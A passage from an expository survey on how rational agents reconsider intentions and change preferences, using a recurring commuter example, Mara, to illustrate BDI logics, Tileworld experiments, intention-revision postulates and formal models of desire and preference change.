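Being willing to reconsider an intention can be a disadvantage, as a puzzle invented by Gregory Kavka shows. In Edward McClennen's version, a billionaire offers you $1 million if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you sick but won't kill you. A machine checks that you have the intention and are capable of acting on it. The money arrives in the morning and nobody can take it back, so by the afternoon you have nothing to gain from drinking. But if you would reconsider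 at that point, you will fail the test at midnight.

McClennen recommends a policy of sticking to such plans. Someone who really has this policy gets a million dollars, drinks the toxin and feels ill. McClennen argues that Bratman ought to agree, because Bratman values coordination between a person's earlier and later selves, and this is a case of it. Bratman disagrees because drinking would obviously be silly by the afternoon. His agent would reconsider then, and therefore never gets the money.

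Bratman conjectures that an engineer designing a planning machine can ignore Smart's problem. The engineer only has to ask which strategy works best in the long run, and could build in McClennen's policy if that is the one. This is plausible for a machine that never examines its own strategy. But Doyle's agents can examine and repeal their rules, so one of them could ask in the afternoon what its policy was for, just as a person could.

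### When may a committed agent let go?

Bratman describes commitment in general terms, and computer scientists who wanted to use his theory needed exact conditions for dropping an intention. In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined intention in terms of belief, time, action and goals. A goal in their sense is something true in all the futures that an agent has chosen from among those it believes possible. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, a handbook chapter on logics of belief, desire and intention, give a simplified version:

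AGoal(φ) = Goal(F φ) ∧ Bel(¬φ)

PGoal(φ) = AGoal(φ) ∧ [AGoal(φ) U (Bel(φ) ∨ Bel(G ¬φ))]

Mara has an achievement goal (AGoal) of catching this morning's 8:00 train if she aims to catch it and believes that she hasn't yet. Her goal is persistent (PGoal) if she will also keep it until she believes either that she has caught the train or that she never will. An intention is a persistent goal that she believes she will achieve by some action of her own.

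Cohen and Levesque's original definition also lets the agent drop the goal if some further condition ψ comes true. Suppose a student returns to his dormitory at night without a key and plans to climb over the wall, but another student arrives and opens the door. The first student hasn't climbed the wall and still could, so he needs ψ to be released from his plan. "The door is open" would be a sensible choice of ψ, but the definition also allows "a cloud passes", in which case he is hardly committed. Meyer and colleagues note that such a general condition makes it difficult to get beyond specific cases.

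The word "until" causes another problem. Each world in this logic has a single future, so whether Mara has a persistent goal tonight depends on what she does tomorrow. If she drops her plan on a whim at six in the morning, then by this definition she didn't have the intention the night before, however settled she felt. It would be more natural to say that she had it and then changed her mind.

A later logic called KARO avoids this by giving the agent a list of the actions it is committed to and treating "commit" and "uncommit" as actions that change the list. The agent can't remove an action while it knows that the action is available and would achieve one of its goals. Meyer and colleagues observe that this makes persistence easier to compute, because one can check it without referring to an endless future.

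Rao and Georgeff's logic of 1991 treats intention as an attitude in its own right, and it lets time branch into several possible futures. "Inevitable" means true on every branch, "optional" means true on at least one, and ◇ means "eventually". They describe three kinds of agent with formulas of the same shape:

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U X]

An agent that intends φ keeps the intention until a condition X is true, and X differs between the three. The last two columns apply them to Mara in two situations. In the first, the railway cancels the 8:00. In the second, the train is running but she no longer wants to go, because her colleague has already phoned her with the answer she needed.

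| Agent | X | After the cancellation | When she no longer wants to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindly committed | BEL(φ): she believes that she has caught the train | Keeps the intention | Keeps the intention |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ): or she no longer believes that she can | Drops it | Keeps the intention |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ): or catching it is no longer among her goals | Drops it | Drops it |

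Blind commitment is even odder than the table suggests, because a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has achieved what it intends, whether or not it has. Rao and Georgeff also propose two axioms, which together imply that an agent believes it can still achieve whatever it intends. So a blindly committed Mara can't accept that the train is cancelled while she keeps her intention to catch it. They also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. Since Mara can lose hers only by believing that she has caught the train, she will sooner or later believe that she has. Rao and Georgeff prove this result for all blindly committed agents.

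The same axioms explain why open-minded Mara gives up after the cancellation, even though her X mentions only goals. She can't keep something as a goal once she stops believing it possible. The axioms also create a difficulty in the last column, where single-minded Mara still intends to catch the train. She must then still have catching it as a goal, so the logic can't describe her as having lost interest. In a program whose goals could change separately from its intentions, she would board a train to a meeting she no longer wanted to attend.

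Open-minded commitment gives the sensible answer in both cases, but an agent that follows it can abandon a plan because of a passing mood. If Mara wakes at six in a warm bed and doesn't care about the meeting for ten minutes, she may drop her plan before the feeling wears off, whereas with single-minded commitment she would get up.

Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, without ψ, is close to single-minded commitment, but the two differ when Mara is unsure. Suppose the departure board goes blank, and she no longer has any opinion about whether she can catch the 8:00. Under single-minded commitment, she can drop her intention to catch it, because she no longer believes that she can. If the intention is a persistent goal, she must keep it, because she doesn't yet believe that she never will.

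### Where a program decides whether to think again

These definitions say when an agent may drop an intention, but not how often it should check. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* (2024), distinguishes reconsidering an intention, which reopens the question, from revising it, which changes the agent's plans if it reaches a new answer. Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001), show where the first of these belongs in the main loop of a belief-desire-intention program:

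1. Observe the world and update beliefs.
2. Decide whether to reconsider. If not, go to step 5.
3. List the options, and choose intentions in the light of current beliefs and existing intentions.
4. If the current plan no longer works for these intentions, make a new one.
5. Carry out the next action in the plan, then return to step 1.

Mara opens her front door and sees that it is raining. She updates her beliefs, decides at step 2 that the rain is no reason to reconsider, and locks the door. At the corner she reads a notice that the railway has cancelled the 8:00 train. This time she reconsiders. She compares taking the car, taking the bus and telephoning, decides to drive, and makes a new plan that starts with going home for her keys. If she had answered "no" at step 2, she would have kept walking to the station, because the program checks whether its plan still works only after deciding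 to reconsider.

Ideally, the answer at step 2 is "yes" exactly when deliberation would change the agent's intentions, but the program can't be sure whether it would without deliberating. Cariani points out that the test must take much less computation than deliberation to be useful, and that it will therefore make mistakes. If the test never made mistakes, the program could do without deliberation.

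Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack had suggested a form for the test in 1988, in a design later known as IRMA. A filter discards any option that conflicts with the agent's current intentions, and an override lets exceptional options through for deliberation. They didn't specify what counts as exceptional. Pollack and Marc Ringuette did so for a simple game in which the agent earns points by reaching goals. Their override lets an option through if:

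points for the new goal − points for the current goal > v

The number v is a simple measure of commitment. If v is 5, a goal worth 12 can't distract the agent from one worth 10, but a goal worth 16 can. If v is minus infinity, the agent considers every other goal, however little it is worth.

Programs in use have often left the choice between plans to the programmer. *Postulates for revising BDI structures* (Grant, Kraus and colleagues, 2010) describes several examples. In the Procedural Reasoning System, the first well-known program of this kind, programmers wrote "meta-plans" for managing other plans. In the language AgentSpeak, they write a selection function. The JAM system instead gives each plan a utility and adopts the plan with the highest.

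### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

In Pollack and Ringuette's game Tileworld, an agent moves around a grid with obstacles and earns points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes appear while it is busy, so it has to decide whether to keep heading for the hole it has chosen or switch to another. They meant the game as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages around an office.

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simpler version to compare agents that reconsidered their intentions at different rates. "Cautious" agents reconsidered at every clock tick, "bold" agents only after finishing what they were doing, and others after a fixed number of ticks. According to Cariani, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time deliberating, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

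Schut and Wooldridge later ran similar experiments in which the agent only had to walk to a hole to score. These experiments also show how the result depends on planning time.

| Feature | Setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the grid | 20 by 20 |
| Score for each hole | 10 |
| Time between new holes | 60 to 240 ticks of the world's clock |
| Life of a hole | 240 to 960 ticks |
| Dynamism (speed of the world relative to the agent) | 1 to 80 |
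| Time needed to make a plan | 0, 1, 2 or 4 of the agent's steps |
| Length of a run | 15,000 steps |
| Number of runs | 25 |

An agent's effectiveness was its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. When planning took no time, the bold agent was more effective up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent was more effective above that. Rough arithmetic makes this figure plausible. The average hole lasts 600 ticks. At a dynamism of 28, that gives the agent about 21 steps, roughly enough to cross the grid. In a slower world, a hole will usually still be there when the agent arrives. At a dynamism of 80, the average hole lasts seven or eight steps, so a bold agent will often be walking towards a hole that has disappeared.

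The cautious agent's performance fell the most as planning took longer. If a plan takes four steps to make and the agent makes a new one before every move, it needs 50 steps to reach a hole ten moves away. The bold agent plans once and needs 14. Caution is therefore better in a fast-changing world only if replanning is quick. Mara has time to glance at a timetable app every few minutes, but not to replan her whole day each time.

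### Letting the agent choose when to reconsider

A designer who doesn't know how fast the world will change can't tell whether to build a bold agent or a cautious one. Schut and Wooldridge therefore built an "adaptive" agent that decides for itself. They borrowed a theory from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat deliberation as another action. The value of deliberating is the improvement it is likely to bring to the agent's next action, minus what is lost by taking the time. The agent deliberates if this value is positive, and otherwise does what it was already going to do.

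Calculating that value exactly would take too long, so the Tileworld agent uses a shortcut. It keeps going if:

distance to its chosen hole < average distance to a square on the grid / estimated number of new holes

The agent estimates how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. If the average square is 10 moves away and two new holes have probably appeared, the threshold is 10 / 2 = 5 moves. The agent then carries on if its hole is 3 moves away, but stops to reconsider if its hole is 8 moves away.

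When planning took no time, the adaptive agent beat both other agents at every speed. When planning took a long time, it scored about as well as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge gave it the rates at which holes appear and disappear, information that an agent outside the laboratory might lack.

As expected, the agent became less committed to its plans as the world sped up. It also became less committed as planning took longer, which is harder to reconcile with Bratman's argument that the time and effort of deliberation are a reason to stick to one's plans. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can change during planning, such as new holes appearing, so the agent needs to replan sooner. But the shortcut leaves out the cost of planning, which their general theory includes, so it ignores a reason to reconsider less often. That may be why the agent's lead over the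 bold agent disappeared.

Cariani objects that the shortcut ignores things that obviously matter, such as how many points a hole is worth and how close the new ones are. He also doubts that an agent using it is reasoning about its own reasoning, since it only compares two features of its surroundings. He proposes a more general test. An agent's view of how desirable an option is depends on several factors, some of which it knows at almost no cost. It should reconsider if an alternative is much better on at least one of those:

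dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current intention) > τᵢ

Here dᵢ is the option's score on factor i, and τᵢ is the threshold for that factor. Mara might reconsider taking the train if another option saves at least 20 minutes or £10. A lift that saves 5 minutes and £12 would meet the price threshold. She would then deliberate properly, and might still prefer the train because she can read on it.

This test works outside Tileworld and takes little computation. It also lets an intention be firmer against some factors than others, so Mara may reconsider her plan for a slightly cheaper journey but not for a slightly faster one. But because the test judges each factor separately, it can make her consider a bad option, such as walking to the next town, which would save her the whole fare. It can also make her ignore a good option that saves 15 minutes and £8 and guarantees a slightly better seat, because no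 single gain is large enough. Cariani has yet to compare the test with its rivals in simulations, which he says is urgent.

### Revising a whole set of intentions

Once Mara has reconsidered and decided to drive, she has to adjust her other intentions to fit. Formal theories of intention revision describe this step, much as AGM does for beliefs. Grant and colleagues compare their own theory with two others. The first, by van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2007), gives procedures for updating an agent's attitudes and a logic that describes the results. In the second, Yoav Shoham (2009) treats beliefs and intentions as entries in a database that has to stay consistent as a planner adds actions to it. His account focuses on what must be true before each action and what will be true after it, and leaves out desires, costs and values. Van Zee and colleagues' household robot, which drops its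 plan to buy food when it learns that it can't afford any, comes from work in Shoham's tradition.

Grant and colleagues include all of these attitudes and attach numbers to them. An intention is a pair consisting of an action and the result it is meant to achieve. Every set of desires has a value, every set of actions has a cost, and the benefit of a set of intentions is the value of the desires it satisfies minus the cost of its actions. In a rational state:

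- the agent's beliefs are consistent
- it believes that it can carry out every action it intends
- its intended results are consistent with each other
- it doesn't intend anything that it believes is already so
- no other set of intentions that meets these conditions has a higher benefit.

When several sets tie for the highest benefit, the agent must choose one that keeps as many of its old intentions as possible and, if a tie remains, one with the fewest intentions. This parsimony condition is their version of conservative change. They justify it by arguing that small changes take less effort and make the agent easier for others to predict.

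Under one of their postulates, an agent that removes a belief does so by AGM contraction, keeps its desires, values and costs unchanged, and moves to a rational state that satisfies the parsimony condition. Suppose attending the meeting is worth 10 to Mara, having her slides there adds 3, and lunch adds 2. Taking the train has a cost of 2 and driving has a cost of 5. Packing her laptop, buying a sandwich and making one each have a cost of 1. She intends to take the train, pack the laptop and buy a sandwich. When she learns that the 8:00 train is cancelled, she has to remove the belief that she can take it.

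| Intentions | Benefit | Old intentions kept |
|---|---|---|
| Before: train, laptop, buy a sandwich | 15 − 4 = 11 | – |
| Drive, laptop, buy a sandwich | 15 − 7 = 8 | 2 |
| Drive, laptop, make a sandwich | 15 − 7 = 8 | 1 |
| Stay at home, buy a sandwich | 2 − 1 = 1 | 1 |

Two sets of intentions tie at 8, and the parsimony condition selects the one in which Mara still buys her sandwich. A separate postulate covers the loss of a desire. If Mara no longer wants to attend the meeting, the journey and the laptop have a cost but no benefit, so she keeps only her intention to buy a sandwich.

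Old intentions matter little in this theory because they only break exact ties. If making a sandwich cost 0.9 instead of 1, Mara would have to make one. She would also have to accept the neighbour's lift at 9.5 in place of the train at 9, although on Bratman's view she could reasonably walk on without much thought. The theory leaves out the time and effort of reconsidering, which was Bratman's main reason for wanting stable intentions.

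Reconsidering intentions could take a lot of computation. Grant and colleagues prove that checking whether an agent could do better with other intentions is NP-complete, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of possible intentions grows. The obvious method is to try every set of intentions, but 30 possible intentions form over a billion sets. Grant and colleagues describe their theory as somewhere between one in which agents commit to their intentions and rarely reconsider them, and one in which agents constantly optimise.

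The theory also covers agents that take orders. In an example from Grant and colleagues, an agent on its way to London has desires worth 1,100 in total when its boss tells it to call a customer and set up a meeting. The call would satisfy none of its desires, so intending to make it would be irrational. Under the postulate for such cases, the agent gains a new desire for the meeting, worth another 1,100, as much as all its other desires together. The intention is now rational, but only because the agent acquired a desire to justify it, which is very close to what the bootstrapping objection forbids. Grant and colleagues accept that the number is arbitrary, and suggest that whoever gave the order may have known something that the agent didn't. That would be a good reason to correct a belief, such as the belief that the customer doesn't matter to the agent's own aims, but a weaker reason to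 start wanting the meeting for its own sake.

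## How can reasoning change desires and preferences?

An agent can change what it wants just by thinking, which is different from gaining a desire because its boss gave an order. Suppose Mara prefers the train to the car because she likes to read on the way, but after thinking it over she prefers the car. She may have concluded that she will probably have to stand on the train. She may have begun to care about leaving when she likes, which she had been ignoring. Or she may have stopped enjoying books. She chooses the car in each case, but different things would make her prefer the train again.

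### When a belief changes

If Mara switches because she expects to stand, her preference for the train was derived from a belief about seats. In *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey provided a convenient way to follow such changes. He measured how much someone wants a thing by how welcome the news of it would be. Good news has a positive desirability and bad news a negative one. Something the agent is already certain of usually gets 0, because it is no news at all. If X and Y can't both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is an average weighted by their probabilities:

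v(X or Y) = [p(X) × v(X) + p(Y) × v(Y)] / [p(X) + p(Y)]

Savage treated acts, circumstances and consequences as different kinds of things, but Jeffrey ranked them all on one scale of desirability. In Jeffrey's theory, Mara can therefore compare how desirable it is that she will take the train with how desirable it is that the train has free seats.

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, works out how desirabilities should change when probabilities do. Let the Aᵢ be the possibilities whose probabilities have changed, and let q stand for the new probabilities. The new desirability of X is:

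w(X) = Σ v(X and Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ | X) − k, where k = Σ v(Aᵢ) × q(Aᵢ)

The number k measures how much better or worse the world has turned out than the agent thought. Subtracting it keeps the value of "no news" at 0.

Suppose Mara is equally likely to take the train or the car, whether or not the train has free seats. Suppose also that she prefers sitting on the train to driving by as much as she prefers driving to standing on the train. She is 0.75 confident that there will be free seats. Then she thinks back over her last few journeys, and her confidence falls to 0.25.

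| News | Desirability before | Desirability after |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the train and gets a seat | 3 | 5 |
| She takes the train and stands | −5 | −3 |
| She drives | −1 | 1 |
| The train has free seats | 1 | 3 |
| The train is full | −3 | −1 |
| She takes the train | 1 | −1 |

Here k is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−3) = −2, so the morning looks worse than she had thought. The desirability of taking the train becomes 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−5) + 2 = −1, and that of driving becomes −1 + 2 = 1, so her preference has reversed. The desirability of a seat on the train has risen from 3 to 5 because she no longer expects one, and hearing that she will get one would be better news than before.

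Mara still wants each thing as much as she did before on the supposition that there are free seats, and on the supposition that there are none. Bradley defines the desirability of X given A as v(X and A) − v(A), when "no news" is 0. Given free seats, taking the train was worth 3 − 1 = 2 to Mara, and it is now worth 5 − 3 = 2. Driving was worth −1 − 1 = −2, and is now worth 1 − 3 = −2. Bradley calls this condition rigidity, and proves that it also keeps her probabilities on each supposition fixed. The rule also keeps the gap between the possibilities themselves constant, so free seats are still better news than a full train by 4.

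Rigidity can fail, as in Bradley's example of someone who learns that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. The experience may change many attitudes that the information alone would not. If Mara remembers the crowded train so vividly that she starts to dislike trains even when she has a seat, the rule no longer applies to her.

Bradley allows the change in probability to come from reflection as well as observation, so Mara's recollection of her journeys can start an update. In another of his examples, one piece of news reverses a preference twice. Friends invite him to the seaside, but he declines because he expects them to go sailing, which he dislikes more than staying at home. Then he hears on the radio that high waves are keeping the boats ashore, and he wants to go. But his friends have probably heard the same news and changed their plans, and he would least like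 to be at the seaside without them, so he stays at home. The second reversal comes only from thinking about what his friends would do. Bradley doubts that any general rule could replace judgement at this step.

Reaching a decision changes desirabilities too. Once Mara prefers the car, she will become more confident that she will drive. If that confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, k is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so the desirability of driving falls from 1 to 0.2 and that of taking the train falls from −1 to −1.8. Wolfgang Spohn and the mathematician Ethan Bolker puzzled over why she should still bother to drive once she is certain that she will, since driving is then no news and has a desirability of 0. Bradley points out that the gap between the two acts is still 2 at 0.9, as it was before she made up her mind. At certainty there is no alternative left to compare, and Jeffrey's answer was that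 her indifference then depends on the fact that she is driving.

### When something else starts to matter

Mara could also switch to the car without changing any belief about the journey. Dietrich and List describe such switches with the model mentioned earlier, in which an agent attends to different properties of its options at different times. They call the set of properties that currently matter to the agent its motivational state, M. A weighing relation, ≥, ranks combinations of properties. The agent likes option x at least as much as option y when the relevant properties of x rank at least as high as those of y:

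x ≽ y in state M exactly when {P in M : x has P} ≥ {P in M : y has P}

Suppose only two properties can matter to Mara, being able to read and being able to leave when she likes. The train has only the first, the car only the second, and the bus neither. Her weighing relation ranks having both properties highest, then only being able to leave when she likes, then only being able to read, then having neither.

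| What matters to Mara | Her preferences |
|---|---|
| Reading | Train first, car and bus tied |
| Leaving when she likes | Car first, train and bus tied |
| Both | Car, then train, then bus |
| Neither | All tied |

Mara begins the evening thinking only about reading, so she prefers the train. Then a neighbour grumbles about having to watch the clock all day. She has always known that a car lets her leave when she likes, but now that matters to her, so she prefers the car. If it stops mattering to her, she will prefer the train again, without having learned or forgotten anything.

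Two axioms lie behind the model:

- If two options have the same properties among those that matter, the agent is indifferent between them.
- If further properties start to matter and neither of two options has any of them, the agent's preference between those two stays the same.

Suppose that whenever two motivational states are possible, the state containing only the properties they share is also possible. Then an agent satisfies both axioms exactly when a single weighing relation produces its preferences in every state. Consider two states in which the same combinations of properties compete. Under the second axiom, properties that neither option has can be removed from each state without changing the agent's preference, until only the shared state is left. In that state, the first axiom requires the agent to treat options with the same relevant properties alike, so the two comparisons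 must agree.

The axioms therefore imply that if Mara prefers the train to the bus when only reading matters to her, she must still prefer it once leaving when she likes also matters, because neither the train nor the bus lets her do that. If she switched to the bus, no weighing of these two properties could explain it. But a defender of the model could say that a third property, such as a low fare, had also started to matter, so the prediction depends on which properties are assumed to matter to her.

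Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain which properties matter to someone and when. A property may matter because the person attends to it, responds to it emotionally, understands what it is like, or is simply aware of it. In one of their examples, a person who has suffered from gallstones starts choosing food by whether it is healthy and stops caring whether it tastes rich. Some properties may also stop others from mattering. Richard Titmuss compared unpaid blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States, and suggested that people who think about the money may stop thinking about the good they are doing. Dietrich and List's model can represent this by excluding any motivational state that contains both properties.

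Dietrich and List allow us to say either that Mara has changed or that she has a deeper preference that has stayed the same. But the fixed weighing relation limits what a shift of attention can do. It can make reading stop mattering to Mara, but it can't make her prefer a journey because she *won't* be able to read, since her weighing relation puts reading above having neither property. To come to dislike books, she would need a new weighing relation, and the model doesn't explain how she could get one.

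### When the ranking itself changes

Logicians have modelled changes to preferences and desires themselves. In the logic of "preference upgrade" that Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu published in 2007, an agent ranks possible worlds from best to worst, and an upgrade changes the ranking. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini 2021) extends the approach to desires. Its agents rank worlds separately by plausibility and by desirability. Changing a desire doesn't alter the plausibility ranking, so an agent can't come to believe something just because it has started to want it.

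Lorini defines two strengths of desire. An agent desires something if it is false in all the least desirable worlds. The agent strongly desires it if every world in which it is true is more desirable than every world in which it is false. The weaker definition oddly implies that if Mara desires to read on the way, she also desires to read on the way and miss her meeting, because any world in which she reads is better than the worst ones. Strong desire doesn't have this consequence.

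An agent can also acquire a desire in two ways. A radical change puts all the worlds in which the desired thing is true above those in which it is false and keeps the old order within each group, as lexicographic revision does for beliefs. A conservative change only takes the least desirable worlds in which the desired thing is false and moves them to the bottom.

Mara travels by a different means in each of four worlds. In the first, a colleague can give her a lift whenever she likes, and she can read on the way. In the second, she takes the train, where she can read but can't leave when she likes. In the third, she takes the bus and can do neither. In the fourth, she drives, so she can leave when she likes but can't read. She dislikes driving so much that she ranks the car last. She then comes to want to be able to leave when she likes, which the lift and the car allow.

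| | Ranking, best to worst | Does she desire to leave when she likes? |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Lift, train, bus, car | No |
| After a conservative change | Lift, train, car, bus | Yes, but not strongly |
| After a radical change | Lift, car, train, bus | Yes, strongly |

She can read in the lift and train worlds. Before the change, both ranked above the other two worlds, so she strongly desired to read. After the conservative change, she still strongly desires to read and still prefers the train to the car. After the radical change, the car ranks above the train, so her desire to read is no longer strong. She still has the desire because she can't read in the worst world.

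Lorini's own example is similar. Two self-driving vehicles meet at a crossroads, and each strongly desires to avoid a collision and to lose no time. One learns that the other is an ambulance carrying a patient. It radically changes its desires and now strongly desires that the ambulance lose no time. It still desires to lose no time itself, but only in the weaker form. A defender of stable preferences could reply that the vehicle always wanted to let ambulances through and has only learned that one is there. The logic works equally well on either reading, because it doesn't depend on what caused the change.

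Lorini proves that any statement about what an agent will want after such a change translates into a statement about its present orders. Mara could therefore work out in advance what she would want after any upgrade she might make. The logic doesn't determine which upgrade she will make, or explain how thinking could lead her to make it. John Broome's account of reasoning is one attempt to describe that step.

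Reflection can also lead someone to drop a desire. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (Souza, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) includes an operation for this called natural contraction. In this logic, an agent desires whatever is true in all the most desirable worlds. To drop a desire, the agent raises the best worlds in which it is false to the top level. Before any of the changes above, Mara's best world was the lift, so she desired both to read and to leave when she liked. If she drops the desire to read, the bus joins the lift at the top. She then also loses her desire to leave when she likes, because the bus doesn't allow it. She also prefers the bus to the train, though she only meant to stop insisting on a book. The operation moves few worlds, but it can still change an agent's mind in strange ways.

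### How a ranking can resist change

The orders in the table can come from a list of priorities. Dick de Jongh and Liu proposed comparing two options by the highest priority on which they differ. Before the change, Mara's list could have been:

1. to read
2. not to drive
3. to leave when she likes

This produces the ranking lift, train, bus, car. Moving "leaving when she likes" up to second place gives the ranking after the conservative change, and moving it to first gives the ranking after the radical change. A priority at the top is hard to defeat because nothing below it can outweigh it. As long as reading stays first, Mara will prefer the train to the car, however the other priorities are reordered. Such lists also suit computers, and Souza and colleagues use a more general version, called a priority graph, to link their logic to agent programs.

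One could instead attach numbers to the worlds, much as Spohn did for beliefs. Suppose the lift has a grade of 6, the train 5, the bus 1 and the car 0. An upgrade then adds n to the grade of every world in which Mara can leave when she likes. The car outranks the bus if n is above 1, but outranks the train only if n is above 5. Her preference for the train over the car is therefore harder to reverse than her preference for the bus over the car.

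Such grades make every strong preference a firm one, although an attitude's strength is different from its fixity. Sven Ove Hansson's model of preference change, which he based partly on AGM, treats the two separately. Each change comes with an index of which options are "loosened", and the model changes the ranking of those options first. Mara might loosen her ranking of journeys to work while keeping her ranking of holidays, even if she cares only mildly about holidays. But whoever uses the model has to supply the index.

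### Desires that give way to other desires

People often set a desire aside without losing it. Thomason (2010), in *Desires and Defaults*, gives the example of someone planning a long-awaited holiday who, while working out the costs, finds that the route is too expensive and involves too much travelling, and decides to visit fewer places. Traditional planning programs can't revise their goals in this way, because they take them as given and only search for ways to reach them.

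Thomason distinguishes wishes from wants. An agent may be unable to fulfil its wishes together or at all, and its wants are the wishes that remain as goals. He represents wishes, and many beliefs, as defaults, which are rules of the form "if A, then C, unless something prevents it". An extension is a set of conclusions that an agent can reach by applying its defaults consistently, and the same defaults may have more than one extension.

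Mara would like to read on the 8:00 train and to be at the depot with her parcel at 8:00, but she believes she can't do both. This gives her two extensions, one in which she takes the train and one in which she delivers the parcel. The logic doesn't determine which one she chooses, and Thomason thinks numerical utilities are the right tool for that.

When a wish conflicts with a belief, the belief takes priority. A hiker who expects rain, and expects to get wet if it rains, has to conclude that he will get wet, however much he would like to stay dry. Without this priority, he could plan to stay dry just by wishing to. Thomason found that the logic still allows some wishful thinking. Suppose someone would like decaffeinated coffee, has no opinion about whether there is any, and knows that he can have it only if there is. No belief blocks the wish, so the logic lets him conclude that he will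 have the coffee, and therefore that there must be some. Thomason's remedy is to combine the logic with planning, so that an agent has to find a feasible way to get what it wishes for.

If Mara decides to deliver the parcel, she no longer wants to read on the train, but the rule behind that want remains. When the depot starts opening at seven, the conflict disappears and the want returns, just as a belief with a recorded reason returns once its exception no longer applies. Hume could accept all of this, because reasoning determines which of Mara's wishes become goals but doesn't produce or remove the wishes themselves.

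### Why does a desire stay firm?

Suppose Mara has preferred the train to the car for twenty years. The accounts explain this differently, so they make different predictions about what would make her switch.

| Account | Why the preference lasts | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley | She expects a seat | Reasons to think that the trains are full |
| Dietrich and List | Reading matters to her whenever she plans a journey | Something that makes leaving when she likes matter too |
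| Upgrades with priorities | Reading is at the top of her list | A change that puts another priority above it |
| Thomason | Nothing blocks her wish to read | A conflict, though only while it lasts |

Bradley's account is the most informative where it applies. With the desirabilities used above, Mara prefers the train as long as she is more than 0.5 confident of a seat. Her preference is therefore as firm as that belief, and theories of entrenchment can then describe how firm the belief is. On Dietrich and List's account, a researcher could also look for evidence besides her choices by asking what she thinks about when she plans a journey. On this account, a preference that holds in every motivational state she can be in will never reverse, however often her attention shifts.

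The explanation from priorities is weaker. If the only evidence that reading comes first on Mara's list is that she keeps choosing the train, the list merely describes her firmness. It becomes useful when it also predicts her choices between hotels or holidays.

All four accounts start from a liking they don't explain, whether for a seat, reading or being free to leave. Stigler and Becker would point to the skills and knowledge Mara has built up in twenty years of train travel, which make it hard for her to change her habits even if she doesn't hold her tastes especially firmly. That explanation would fail if she moved to a country where those skills were useless and still went out of her way to take the train.

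## Can reasoning make an agent's attitudes coherent?

Savage required preferences to be complete and transitive, but decision theorists seldom explain how people come to meet such conditions. The philosopher John Broome thinks these theorists assume that people who know what rationality requires can become rational by reasoning, and he asks whether that is true. In *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019) turned his theory into a mathematical model. They found that reasoning as Broome describes it can add attitudes that an agent's existing attitudes require, but can't remove conflicts between those existing attitudes.

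### Forming an intention and discovering one

In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, Broome describes reasoning as a process in which some of a person's attitudes cause a new one. Suppose you intend to go to a conference and learn that you have to register in advance. Your intention and your new belief cause you to intend to register. For this to be conscious reasoning, you have to be conscious of what the attitudes are about and derive the new one by following a rule. You needn't be able to state the rule, just as you can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. Following a bad rule still counts as reasoning, as when someone who believes that rain makes the train late concludes from a late train that it is raining.

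The rule has to depend on the kind of attitude as well as its content. Intending to go to the conference and believing that you will go have the same content, but they can lead to different conclusions.

People can reason with preferences too. Broome, crediting the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, noticed that English speakers can express a preference with the word "rather". Mara might form a new preference by thinking, "Rather the train than the car, and rather the car than the bus, so rather the train than the bus."

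*Reasoning in attitudes* (Dietrich and Staras 2022) distinguishes reasoning in attitudes, which can form new ones, from reasoning about attitudes, which only produces beliefs about them. Suppose Mara thinks, "I shall be at the meeting. I won't get there unless I take the train. So I shall take the train." She has formed an intention. Suppose instead that she decided to take the train last week, forgot about it, and finds a ticket in her coat pocket. She thinks, "I bought a ticket, so I must have been planning to take the train." She has discovered an intention she already had. A colleague who saw the ticket could have drawn the same conclusion, but could not have formed the intention for her.

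Broome gives a similar example of a forgotten intention. Someone who always shops on Fridays learns in July that the shops will be closed on the last Friday in August, and decides to shop the day before instead. By early August he has forgotten this, and would tell anyone who asked that he will shop on that Friday. But when the week comes he will remember and go on Thursday, so Broome thinks he has intended to all along.

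Reasoning about one's own attitudes works best for people who are already rational. If Mara reasons, "I believe I ought to go, so I intend to go", her inference is reliable as long as she always intends to do what she believes she ought to do. If she believes she ought to go but hasn't yet formed the intention, her conclusion is false. Reasoning in attitudes can help her because it can produce the missing intention.

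### Three kinds of requirement

For Broome, rationality is good order among a person's attitudes at one time. His *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006) gives the examples of not having contradictory beliefs and not intending something one believes to be impossible. There is often more than one way to meet a requirement. If Mara intends to be at the meeting and believes that this depends on her deciding to take the train, it is irrational for her to have both attitudes without intending to take the train. She could fix this by forming that intention or by giving up the meeting.

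In the model, a theory of rationality is the set of states it counts as rational, and its requirements are the conditions all those states meet. Dietrich and colleagues single out three kinds of requirement.

| Requirement | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do not hold all the attitudes in the set F | Mara doesn't prefer both the train to the car and the car to the train |
| Completeness | Hold at least one attitude in the set U | She prefers the train to the car, or the car to the train, or is indifferent |
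| Closedness | If you hold all the attitudes in the set P, hold the attitude c | If she prefers the train to the car and the car to the bus, she prefers the train to the bus |

A reasoning rule r consists of a set of premise attitudes P and a conclusion attitude c. It changes a state C as follows:

C|r = C ∪ {c} if P ⊆ C, and C|r = C otherwise

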